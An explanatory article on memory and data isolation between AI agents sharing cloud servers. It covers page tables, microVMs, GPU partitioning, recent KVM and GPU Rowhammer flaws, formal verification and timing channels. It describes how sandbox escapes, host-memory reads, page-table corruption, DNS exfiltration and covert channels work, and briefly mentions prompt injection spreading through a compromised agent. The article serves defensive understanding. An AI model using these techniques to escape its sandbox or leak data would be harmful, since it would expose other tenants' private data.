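# How AI agents sharing a datacenter keep their memory and data separate

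## What two agents on one server share, and what each needs to protect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls tools and keeps state to carry out a task. The tools are other programs, such as a database, a web search or a place to run code. The state is whatever the agent has gathered and would need to resume after an interruption. Most agents now run in datacenters, on machines that don't belong to the agent's owner. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Databricks all sell platforms for running agents, according to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025). Sharing machines is cheaper than giving each agent its own, but it puts strangers' private data on the same chips. Computer scientists have worked on keeping such data apart since the first multi-user machines. Agents make this harder because they keep more state, in more places,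 for longer.

For example, agent A might draft letters from a clinic's patient records while agent B writes code for another customer. Both run on one server and query the same language model. The clinic and B's owner are tenants, customers whose programs share hardware with those of other customers. The operator is the company that runs the datacenter and controls its host software and machines.

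### The machine they share

The server has processors, which execute programs' instructions, and main memory, where running programs keep their data. It also has disks, and graphics chips (GPUs) that do the language model's arithmetic and have their own memory. Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so each processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches.

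An operating system sits between the programs and the hardware. Its core, the kernel, runs with full privileges, hands out memory and processor time, and can read any program's data. To rent one computer to several customers, the operator adds a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines on the computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own kernel, so A's kernel has no power over B's. The hypervisor has power over both, and whoever controls it can ordinarily read everything in either virtual machine.

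How much separation an agent gets depends on what its owner rents. *Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a service that gives every user session its own small virtual machine, then shuts the machine down and clears its memory when the session ends. AWS also lets customers run several agents on one machine with a shared filesystem. It warns that those agents "are not isolated from each other", though the machine is within a single customer's account. A and B belong to different customers, so we will assume that each has its own virtual machine. They still share the model server, the program that runs the language model on the GPU and answers both of them.

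### One letter, from request to reply

A doctor at the clinic asks for a letter telling a patient to repeat a kidney test. The request travels over the network encrypted, and A's control program decrypts it. The decrypted text then stays in process memory, the part of main memory that belongs to A's running program.

To get the patient's record, A sends the clinic's database a credential, a secret string that proves A is allowed to make the request. The credential is more valuable to a thief than the record because it gives access to every record A may read.

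Next A assembles the context window, the text the model will process at once. Here it contains A's standing instructions, the doctor's request, the record and perhaps a couple of earlier letters. The model server first computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in this text. It stores them in GPU memory as the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step to avoid reprocessing earlier text.

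That matters because A will probably send another request. The model's first answer may be a tool call, such as a request to look up the laboratory's normal range, rather than a letter. A runs the lookup, appends the result and sends the whole text again. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop in Microsoft's own products. In a research agent, the median session made 13 model calls, and the software issued 89% of all calls without a person asking. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call.

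The caches are large. Microsoft's models are confidential, so Arya and colleagues estimated sizes from the published layout of Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers per head. Keys and values are stored separately at two bytes per number, so each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A context of 10,000 tokens takes about 3.3 GB and one of 68,000 about 22 GB, for text that would fit in a few hundred kilobytes on disk. A letter-drafting agent probably needs far less than a research agent, and models differ in how much they store. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of up to 11 GB for one session of a coding assistant.

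B's cache is in the same GPU memory as A's. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) describes it as routine to keep 20 caches on one datacenter GPU. Giving each agent a separate context helps protect privacy and also reduces computation. Part of the model's work grows with the square of the text's length, so one prompt of 20,000 tokens takes five times as much of that work as five prompts of 4,000.

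Some tools run code. If A fills in the clinic's letter template with a script, the script runs in a sandbox, a walled-off environment for unchecked code. Running code is a small part of A's work but most of B's. Chang and colleagues found that a sandbox's memory use typically peaked at about 0.8 GB, but reached 28 GB while one agent compiled and tested software. The sandbox's location also affects how secure the credential is. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service that runs the control program separately from the sandbox, because in the simpler design the agent's code ran right next to the owner's credentials.

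Before finishing, A writes a note in its long-term store that this patient wants large print. Such a store is often a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning. It tends to be much smaller than the KV cache (Chang and colleagues report a median of 7.4 MB per session for a research agent). But it is harder to replace, because the server can recompute a discarded KV cache from the text, while an agent that loses its store can no longer do its work correctly. Last, A sends a message requesting an appointment to a booking agent that another firm runs for the clinic.

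Once the doctor has the letter, agent A goes idle, but its state stays in memory. Chang and colleagues found production sessions that waited minutes to hours between steps with their state still in place. Arya and colleagues estimate that a service that held the cache of every live research session would be running the model for only 5.6% of the time it held that cache. The clinic's data would therefore sit idle for most of its time in memory, a few gigabytes away from a stranger's data.

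### Reading and changing

An agent has an informational boundary when others can read or change its state only through channels opened for that purpose. The message to the booking agent passes through such a channel. If a line of the patient's record turns up in B's memory, information has crossed the boundary. The definition covers only how information travels, so if A mistakenly includes the diagnosis in its message to the booking agent, the boundary still holds even though the patient's privacy has been breached.

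The boundary has to stop anyone else from reading an agent's state, which is confidentiality, or changing it, which is integrity. The common definition in NIST's *confidentiality*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Another definition in the entry adds that the term covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, from an open-source security foundation, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction".

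| A's state | Where it sits | What a reader gains | What a meddler can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working data | Process memory | The request, the record, the draft | Alter the letter after the model has written it |
| Context window | Process memory, then the model server | Everything A is working from | Insert false findings or new instructions |
| KV cache | GPU memory | A way to reconstruct the conversation | Make the model continue from text A never sent |
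| Long-term store | Disk or database | Notes on many patients | Plant an error that returns in later letters |
| Credentials | Process memory or a separate vault | The clinic's database, with A's rights | Lock A out |
| Messages | Network, then the booking agent's memory | Names and dates | Move or cancel appointments |

Confidentiality and integrity can fail separately. An intruder who copies the patient's record breaks confidentiality without changing the record. An intruder who replaces today's long-term store with last year's backup may be unable to read any of it, but A will then draft letters from an outdated allergy list. The second failure is more likely to be noticed, because a doctor may spot an odd letter. Lampson (1973) observed in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, while a program that leaks its customer's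 data generally leaves none.

Security people usually add availability, meaning that the system works when its users need it. The boundary does not include availability, and on a rented machine it hardly could, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

### Four intruders

The weakest intruder is another tenant, here B's owner or someone who has taken over B. This intruder controls everything inside B's virtual machine and nothing outside it, but can still run any program there, measure how long operations take, and send any text to the shared model server.

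The next threat is a cooperating agent, such as the booking agent, that an intruder has taken over. It may have no more power over the server than B does, but A accepts its messages, and in some designs the two share a memory store. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that an intruder who controls one agent in a team can use it to influence the others. The intruder can do this with prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions.

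The operator's software is far more powerful. Bodea and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the host operating system, the device drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler. Such an adversary can read or alter any memory that lacks special protection, delay A's work, or replay old messages to A. This could happen even if the operator is honest, because one stolen administrator's password might be enough to give an attacker that control.

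The last threat is a person with physical access to the machine, who can open the case, attach instruments to the wiring or carry off a disk. Many designs that promise protection from the operator don't cover physical attacks. Bodea and colleagues exclude them, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, treats invasive ones as a remaining risk. A clinic that reads "protected from the cloud provider" should therefore ask whether that includes protection from the provider's technicians.

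This order, which ranks intruders by their power over the machine, is open to dispute. Forough and colleagues leave out the intruder with physical access, rank an outsider who can only send malicious text lowest, and rank the compromised agent highest, above the operator. They have a point, because hardware can hide A's memory from the operator but cannot ensure that a genuine message from a trusted partner is true.

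### Signals that nobody opened a channel for

B can learn about A without reading any of A's memory. Suppose the two take turns on a processor, and A's work pushes B's data out of the processor's cache. B's next read takes slightly longer, and from the delay B can infer something about what A has been doing. The delay is a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals what another program is doing. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* has a narrower definition that covers only leaks from cryptographic equipment through timing, power use, electromagnetic emissions or sound. The wider definition is more useful for agents because the secret may just as well be a diagnosis as a cryptographic key.

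A covert channel is a side channel that two programs deliberately use to communicate when they are forbidden to. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes the sender in a side channel as an unwitting victim and the sender in a covert channel as an accomplice. Lampson, who described the problem half a century ago, gave the example of a program that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use while a second program watches the system speed up and slow down. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. NIST's *covert channel* entry specifies that the programs make such a transfer without exceeding their access permissions.

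For A, a covert channel requires malicious code inside the agent, perhaps in a software library used by the tool that fills in letter templates. Ge and colleagues concentrate on side channels because they consider covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. That seems right for a machine with an open internet connection. But if the clinic lets A connect only to the clinic's own database, covert channels matter a good deal, because one to B might be the malicious code's only way to send data out.

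### What isolation, encryption and access control each do

With memory isolation, the hardware lets B's program directly access only the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to B. This is a strong defence against other tenants but does little against the operator, whose software assigns the memory.

Encryption makes data unreadable to intruders by scrambling it with a key, a secret number without which nobody can feasibly unscramble it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe its purpose as making data safe to send or store in "a physically unprotected environment", such as a disk that someone carries out of the building. Data in use is harder to protect this way. The model cannot ordinarily draft a letter from scrambled text, so the record has to exist in readable form somewhere while the chips work on it, with the key close by. Encryption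 alone also does not stop anyone from overwriting the data or replacing it with an old copy.

Access control determines which requests the system grants. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant, and that the model, the document search and the cache each check the token before returning any data. The clinic could use a similar check to let the booking agent see only free dates. Isolation doesn't help there, because the clinic wants the two agents to communicate. Access control doesn't stop B from timing the processor's cache, because B does this without requesting A's data.

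## Page tables, containers and virtual machines: keeping memory apart

A program refers to memory only by its own addresses, and the processor converts each one to a location in the memory chips every time the program reads or writes. The processor looks up each conversion in a page table, which the kernel writes and the program cannot change. Keeping A's patient records away from B depends mostly on who can write these tables and whether the processor is using the right one.

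### One address, two places

In the simplest case, A and B are two programs running under one kernel. The kernel divides each program's addresses into pages of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and physical memory into frames of the same size. Since 4,096 is 1000 in hexadecimal, the last three hexadecimal digits of an address give the position inside a page, and the digits before them give the page's number.

If both programs read address 0x2A10 (0x marks a hexadecimal number), they are both asking for page 2, offset 0xA10. A's table maps page 2 to frame 71, which is 0x47, so A reads physical address 0x47A10. B's table maps page 2 to frame 305, which is 0x131, so B reads physical address 0x131A10.

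B cannot reach A's frame 71 by trying other addresses. Each address either leads to a frame that the kernel has given B or hits an empty entry, and then the processor stops the access and hands control to the kernel. Entries also carry permission bits, so the kernel can let both programs read the same copy of a library but not change it.

The kernel stores each program's page table as a tree of small tables, because a single flat table would be far too big. Server processors commonly use 48-bit addresses. The offset takes 12 bits, which leaves 36 for the page number, and 2^36 entries of 8 bytes come to about 550 GB per program. The tree typically has four levels with 512 entries per table (4 × 9 + 12 = 48 bits), and the kernel leaves out the branches that a program doesn't use. The processor holds a pointer to the top table. The tables sit in ordinary memory, and the processor follows whatever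 entries are there. In 2026 researchers exploited this to attack both processors and GPUs.

A and B actually each have their own virtual machine, which adds a second translation. A's kernel fills in A's page table as if it controlled the whole computer, and might map page 2 to frame 9. The hypervisor keeps a nested page table for each virtual machine, and A's maps frame 9 to real frame 71. B's kernel may also pick frame 9, which B's nested table maps to real frame 305. Even if B's owner takes over B's kernel and writes anything they like in its page tables, they can't reach real frame 71, because every frame number in those tables is still translated through a nested table that only the hypervisor can write.

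Nested tables slow down address translation. The processor needs four reads of the nested tables to find each of the four guest tables, plus one to read the guest table itself, which comes to 20 reads. Translating the final address takes another four. The worst case is therefore 24 memory reads, compared with four without virtualization, though processors avoid most of them by caching recent translations.

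Disks, network cards and GPUs can read and write main memory without involving the processor, so they would bypass all these tables. Servers prevent this with an IOMMU, a unit that applies page tables to requests from devices. If the hypervisor gives B's machine direct use of a network card, the IOMMU confines the card to B's frames.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

An operator can put A and B in separate virtual machines, or use methods that take fewer computing resources but separate them less thoroughly. The options differ mainly in how much software the agents share. All of this shared software belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold.

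An ordinary running program, or process, has its own page table but shares the kernel and usually many files with other processes. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a private set of files, list of processes and network. It looks like a separate machine from the inside, but it shares its kernel with the other processes on the host. Code in the container can send that kernel several hundred kinds of request, and a serious bug in how the kernel handles any of them may let the code escape.

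gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the real one. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, answers most requests itself and passes a much narrower set to the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then the host kernel.

Small virtual machines, or microVMs, give each workload its own kernel and use nested page tables to confine it to its own memory. Firecracker is the best-known software for running them. AWS released it around 2018 to run its Lambda service, according to ByteByteGo's *How Vercel Cut Build Wait Times From 90 Seconds To 5*, and Lambda now uses it for millions of functions at a time. The paper *Firecracker* presents the design as a way to avoid both the overhead of conventional virtual machines and the security compromises of containers. Firecracker imitates only the few devices that a short-lived workload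 needs, while other projects had built on QEMU, which imitates many kinds of hardware and had more than 1.4 million lines of code.

The figures below come from *Agent Runtime Isolation*, a blog's comparison of sandbox technologies, except for the process start-up time, which comes from Agentic AI's online guide *Agent Sandboxing*.

| Method | What A and B share | Start-up time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
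| Process with kernel filters | The host kernel and some files | Under 10 ms | Very little |
| Docker container | The host kernel | 10–50 ms | About 10 MB |
| gVisor | A narrow part of the host kernel | About 100 ms | About 20 MB |
| Firecracker microVM | The hypervisor and the host's device and network code | About 125 ms | About 5 MB |
| Kata Containers (a container inside a small virtual machine) | Much the same as Firecracker | About 200 ms | About 30 MB |

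The 5 MB for Firecracker covers only the program that manages the virtual machine. The guest's kernel and software need memory too, often far more. Operators can save much of this memory by starting many machines as copies of one that is already running. Brooker (2025), an engineer at AWS, explains that each copy shares a page with the others until it writes to that page, and then gets a private copy. Operators have to keep the copies from producing the same random numbers, because they could then generate identical secret keys.

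Start-up times in practice depend more on the platform than on the isolation method. In 2026, LogRocket, a software company, timed five agent platforms from the request for a new sandbox to the first command running in it. E2B, which uses Firecracker, took 717 ms, and Daytona, which uses Docker containers by default, took 742 ms. Vercel, which also uses Firecracker, took 1,852 ms, and Modal, which uses gVisor, took 2,437 ms. If a microVM boots in about 125 ms, most of the wait comes from steps other than booting, and speed is a poor reason to put a stranger's code in a plain container.

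Platforms seem to have reached the same conclusion. Of the 15 in LogRocket's comparison, eight run agents' code in microVMs, and five of those use Firecracker. Modal and Google use gVisor, although Modal itself also mentions virtual machines. Northflank and OpenSandbox offer a choice. Only Daytona, Cloudflare and AIO Sandbox start from containers, and Daytona sells stronger isolation as an option. Cloudflare also offers a lighter method that separates programs inside a single process.

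An agent's safety depends partly on how well the operator has confined the other agents on the same host. Suppose the clinic pays for a microVM for A, and the operator runs B in a plain container on the same host. If B's code breaks into the host kernel, it controls the software that manages A's virtual machine, and A's nested page table no longer protects A's memory. The clinic can find out what kind of sandbox it has rented, but it usually can't control what other customers on the host have rented.

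### When the wall holds and the host does not

A flaw that became public in October 2026 showed that the host kernel has some exposure under Firecracker. *Agent Runtime Isolation* wrongly lists that exposure as "None".

Vercel (2026) calls the microVM the standard way for agents to run untrusted code. Its sandboxes put each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and relies on the microVM for security. It assumes that the code inside is hostile and fully controls its own kernel. In August it offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out of the sandboxes, with up to $50,000 for a way to read or change another customer's data.

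One entrant did read some of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, found a flaw in how the Linux kernel handles certain network packets. Yibelo only had to run code inside a sandbox and send packets from it. On Vercel's live servers, each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. This is slow, since reading a gigabyte would take some 31 million packets, but the guest could keep sending them, and a credential is only a small amount of data. On test machines built to match Vercel's, Yibelo used the same flaw to crash the host and take full control of it. Vercel said that no entrant had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets.

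The nested page tables worked throughout, but isolation also depended on the host's networking code safely handling any packet a guest sent, and it failed to do so. The host has to run some code for its guests, if only to deliver their network traffic, and that code can read the host's memory. pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration and considered it better hardened than is usual in the industry. So this seems to be a general weakness of the arrangement, and Vercel said other large clouds share it.

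Yibelo said that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the "primary reasoning engine" for the research, with people directing it and checking its findings. This ought to worry operators, because the kernel code that separates customers is large and old, and searching it for mistakes now takes much less work.

A microVM also doesn't restrict what an agent sends over a network connection that the platform leaves open. LogRocket describes how the security firm BeyondTrust got data out of an AWS agent service that ran on Firecracker. The supposedly sealed sandbox could still look up internet domain names, and researchers used the lookups to carry messages without breaking out of the virtual machine.

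### The November 2026 KVM flaw

Firecracker depends on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. On November 18, 2026, the firm Terra Security disclosed a flaw in KVM, CVE-2026-99312. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and colleagues used an ordinary virtual machine on the cloud provider DigitalOcean to read about 127 GB of the host's memory. On a shared server, some of that memory can belong to other customers' virtual machines. DigitalOcean confirmed that the exploit worked on its hosts.

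The attack required a host that had an AMD processor and had enabled nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself. The attacker also needed full control of a virtual machine on that host, which anyone who rents one normally has.

A pointer tells the processor where to find the top of the nested page table. While an inner virtual machine runs, the processor uses a different pointer, and KVM must restore the outer machine's pointer when the inner machine stops. After one kind of reset, KVM skipped this step, so the outer machine kept running with an old pointer to a page that the kernel had already freed for reuse. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) relays Terra's explanation that a page whose contents the guest controlled could then end up where the processor expected a page table.

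In the example, B's owner could then write an entry that points to frame 71, and the processor would follow it to the patient's record. The separation depended on the processor using only nested tables that the hypervisor wrote. Once that was no longer true, nothing else kept B's machine out of A's memory, unless that memory was encrypted.

On DigitalOcean the researchers only read memory. They tested writing on their own server, which had no other customers on it, and changed 32 bytes of their choice in the host kernel's memory. So the flaw threatened integrity as well as confidentiality. An intruder could have copied A's database credential, or altered a letter after the model had written it.

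The mistake came from an earlier security fix. In September 2022, Cascella's *Bug 2130278 (CVE-2022-3344)* (2022) recorded a low-severity flaw in the same part of KVM. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-3344* explains that a malicious virtual machine could use an inner one to crash the host. According to Terra's researchers, the fix made KVM switch back to the outer machine's records on a reset but left out the page-table pointer. The resulting bug could expose everything on the server and lasted just under four years.

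Terra reported the flaw through DigitalOcean's reward programme. The KVM maintainers learned of it on October 21 and merged a fix on November 2, and DigitalOcean patched its servers without restarting them. Other operators were slower to get the fix. When KBY Technologies checked on November 21, three days after publication, Debian had not yet fixed its stable releases, but operators could protect themselves by turning off nested virtualization.

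Ratings of the flaw differ a lot. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, gave it a preliminary 5.6. The Register, a technology news site, reported 5.5 and called the flaw "modest" because exploiting it requires AMD hardware and a feature that most businesses don't use.

Sources disagree about why Red Hat's number is lower. The Hacker News reports that Red Hat counted only denial of service, while KBY Technologies says Red Hat's assessment is similar to the kernel team's but treats the attack as harder to carry out. Under the CVSS 3.1 scoring formula, raising the difficulty from low to high only reduces the score from 8.8 to 7.8 for an attack by a local user that reaches beyond the user's own machine. Also removing the impact on confidentiality and integrity gives exactly 5.6. The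 Hacker News is therefore probably right, and if so, the test on DigitalOcean refutes Red Hat's rating.

The Register argues more convincingly that few machines meet the conditions. Terra says that many of the cloud providers it surveyed had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD hosts. But according to the kernel team's record, the feature is on by default, so an operator who never considered the question may well be exposed. KBY Technologies argues that a low score reflects how many machines are at risk, not how severe the flaw is for them. That seems right, and a clinic with data on an affected host should care about the severity.

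There are no reports of anyone using the flaw outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because there is no guidance on detecting past attempts. Someone who merely read A's memory might have left no trace that the clinic or the operator would know to look for.

Nested virtualization has caused this kind of trouble before. Processors handle two layers of address translation in hardware, one for a program and one for its virtual machine. A virtual machine inside another needs a third layer, so KVM combines two of the layers in software, using intricate code. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, had found flaws in KVM's nested support for Intel processors and then looked for a way to escape a virtual machine through the AMD version.

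In July 2026, Kim's *Januscape* (2026) disclosed an escape that worked on both makes of processor. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* warned that a customer with nested virtualization could use it to run code as the host's administrator and take over every other virtual machine on that host. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reported another escape on Arm processors with nested virtualization enabled. Kernel maintainers had also just repaired Zapscape, a KVM escape that TuxCare, which sells kernel patches, traces to code from 2008.

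Turning off nested virtualization wherever strangers share a host looks like the least disruptive protection. Red Hat already described the feature as unsupported for production use in its notice on the 2022 flaw. Some customers would still lose a feature they need, for instance to run phone emulators. B might be one of them if it tests mobile apps, and an operator could put such customers on separate hosts.

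### Sharing a GPU

GPUs have page tables too. The GPU's driver, which runs on the host with kernel privileges, writes a separate set for each process and keeps it in the GPU's own memory. On NVIDIA's GPUs, which dominate the market, operators can divide a chip among customers in three main ways.

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole chip. Their data stays in GPU memory between turns, and only the page tables keep each program's data separate. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once, which uses the chip better but makes the programs depend on more shared components. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on certain server models, splits the chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and share of cache and memory. MIG separates customers most firmly of the three, though some signals still leak between partitions.

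Page tables, containers and virtual machines don't separate A's KV cache from B's, because both caches belong to a single model server process and the GPU gives that process one set of page tables. The hardware cannot distinguish a clinic's data from a software firm's within the same process, so only the server's own bookkeeping keeps the caches apart.

The clinic could ask for a separate model server in a MIG partition, but this is realistic only for small models. Llama-2-70B, the model behind the cache sizes given earlier, needs 140 GB for its weights alone at two bytes per weight, and a seventh of an 80 GB GPU is little more than 10 GB. For a private copy of a model that large, a customer would have to pay for whole GPUs.

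Page tables control who can reach memory now, but they don't erase what the last user left there, so that has to be done separately. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so an attacker could read the leftover data just by running a program on the same GPU. An AMD card leaked about 5.5 MB per run, or about 181 MB over one query to a model with 7 billion parameters, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. They did not find the problem on NVIDIA's chips, and the affected makers have since released fixes for at least some devices. The flaw is easy to overlook because a GPU that doesn't clear this memory still computes everything correctly.

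### Bit flips in a GPU's page tables

The KVM flaw was a software mistake, which a patch could repair. GPUs turned out to have a problem in the memory chips themselves.

Main memory and GPU memory store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges leak away, so the chip refreshes them many times a second. If a program reads some rows repeatedly and very fast, neighbouring rows can lose charge faster than the refresh restores it, and a 1 may turn into a 0 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. Page tables don't prevent it because the program never accesses the row it damages.

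In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed the Rowhammer effect on a separate graphics card for the first time. They attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that clouds also rent out, and caused eight bit flips across the four memory banks they tried. One flip was enough to wreck an image-recognition model, and accuracy fell by 56% to 80% across five models.

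The reason is how computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has five bits for its exponent, and the highest of them is worth 16. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is so large that the weights around it barely affect the result.

A model that fails so badly is at least easy to notice. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the page tables instead, with much worse results. Flipping a single bit in a page-table entry can change the number of the frame it leads to. Frame 305 in binary is 100110001, and flipping the leading bit gives 49. Turning 305 into 71 would take six flips, so an attacker cannot simply redirect an entry to a chosen victim's frame. But the attacker can arrange for one damaged entry to lead to a page that holds part of the attacker's own page table. The attacker can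 then write entries at will and reach every frame in the GPU. B's owner would be in the same position as with the KVM flaw, even if the driver's rules about who may use which memory contained no mistake.

The attacker needed permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, and the card's error correction had to be turned off. Under these conditions, Lin and colleagues could read and write all of the GPU's memory. They stole secret keys from NVIDIA's encryption library while it was in use. They also copied a language model's weights, and altered one instruction in a mathematics library so that models' accuracy fell to zero.

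They then used the GPU to gain administrator access to the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU correctly confined the GPU to the memory the driver had assigned to it. But the driver kept data there that it used without checking, and by corrupting that data the researchers made the driver damage the kernel's memory. An IOMMU limits where a device can write, but it doesn't ensure that the host's software checks what it reads from there.

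These results don't cover much of the hardware that serves large models. Lin and colleagues did not test MIG or NVIDIA's virtual GPUs. They also did not attack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which datacenter chips such as the A100 and H100 use, and nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. GPUBreach therefore does not show that A or B is in danger if their model runs on an H100.

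HBM may still be vulnerable, though. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in one generation of HBM began to flip after about 20,000 rapid accesses to a row, and NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected. The obstacle for attackers may be mostly the effort of working out each new memory's undocumented layout and getting past its built-in defences, as they have repeatedly done with other types of memory.

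The obvious countermeasure is error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. These bits typically let the chip repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. On cards like the A6000, error correction can slow programs by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with it off by default. Earlier Rowhammer attacks have got past error correction on ordinary computer memory, so it is not complete protection. But no one has shown GPUBreach working against it, and a slowdown of up to 10% is acceptable where strangers share a card.

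### Proving that memory stays apart

Experts reviewed the 2022 repair to KVM, but it was in use for four years before anyone noticed what it had missed. Formal verification is an alternative to relying on people to find such omissions. Engineers write down precisely what the software must do and prove mathematically that the code does it in every case, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

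The best-known example is seL4, a kernel small enough to verify whole. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match a mathematical specification. Later work proved that the specification keeps programs apart. Under the integrity theorem, a program can change only what its permissions allow. The confidentiality theorem, by Murray and colleagues (2013), is more subtle and compares two possible histories of the machine.

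Suppose two runs initially look identical to B and differ only in A's data, such as which patient the letter concerns. The notation s ~ t means that B cannot tell state s from state t. The proof must show that s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t) for every kernel operation, except where the owners have opened a channel from A to B. By induction, the two runs then continue to look identical to B, so nothing B does can reveal which run it is in.

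A proof of this kind would have caught the KVM flaw. It has to show that the processor's pointer always leads to a table the hypervisor wrote, and it would have failed at the reset that left the old pointer in place. Developers also have to redo the proof when the code changes, so they would have noticed the side effect of the 2022 repair before adding it.

But operators run their clouds on Linux and KVM, which are far larger than seL4 and change constantly. AWS has responded by putting the code that separates virtual machines into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with machine-checked proofs that it keeps them separate. It announced the engine in December 2025, along with its Graviton5 processors. A bug elsewhere in the hypervisor then need not expose one customer's memory to another. The design is sensible, but it protects only customers on machines that have the engine.

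The other obstacle has been the labor involved. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, a figure that Anthropic repeats in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In that project, which involved a partner called Theorem, the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Many of the properties are narrower than seL4's. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Proving that a hypervisor keeps its guests apart would take far more, and hypervisors are full of concurrent code, which is much harder to verify. But the same tools that make flaws in kernels easier to find may also make it practical to prove the flaws absent, at least in components as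 small as AWS's.

All these proofs start from a mathematical description of the hardware and hold only if the real machine matches it. The processor has to follow page tables as its manual describes, devices have to stay within the memory the IOMMU gives them, and memory has to return the value that software last stored there. GPUBreach broke the last of these assumptions, so even if a fully verified driver had written correct page tables, the GPU would have used damaged ones. The proof of confidentiality for seL4 also leaves out time, so it does not rule out B learning something from how long an operation takes.

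## Leaks through the timing of shared hardware

The clinic trusts agent A with patient records, but A includes software that other people wrote. In 1973 Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the question of how a customer can use a program and be sure that it passes the customer's data to nobody else. Blocking the program's access to files and the network isn't enough. In one of Lampson's examples, the program encodes the data in the customer's bill for using it.

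Goguen and Meseguer set a strict standard for confinement in 1982, which they called noninterference. A does not interfere with B if B observes exactly the same things whatever A does. Write O(a, b) for everything B observes when A does a and B does b. Noninterference then requires

O(a, b) = O(a′, b)

for any two things, a and a′, that A might do. The seL4 proof establishes much the same property for the contents of memory. But B can also read a clock, and once O includes clock readings, A breaks the rule if its work makes a single one of B's reads take 80 nanoseconds longer.

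### Why correct page tables still leak

Page tables determine which memory B may read, but the read's speed depends on caches, memory buses and other parts that A also uses. Designers add most of these parts to make typical programs faster, so a program can detect their state by timing itself, as Buckley, Sison and colleagues explain in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023).

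Program B can time a cache after program A has finished, but a kernel can defend against this by clearing the cache before B's turn. Clearing doesn't work for a memory bus, which leaks only while both programs are using it, because they share its limited capacity. The model server's prompt cache can also leak through timing, since it makes some replies arrive sooner.

### Counters shared across GPU partitions

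NVIDIA's GH200 puts a CPU and a GPU on one module and lets the GPU read main memory directly, which helps when a KV cache is too large for the GPU's own memory. The GPU counts how often it reads each 2 MB region of main memory. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves the page in use into GPU memory, where later reads are faster. The chip has only 256 counters, in eight groups of 32. If a group is full, the GPU reuses one of its counters for the new region and loses the old count.

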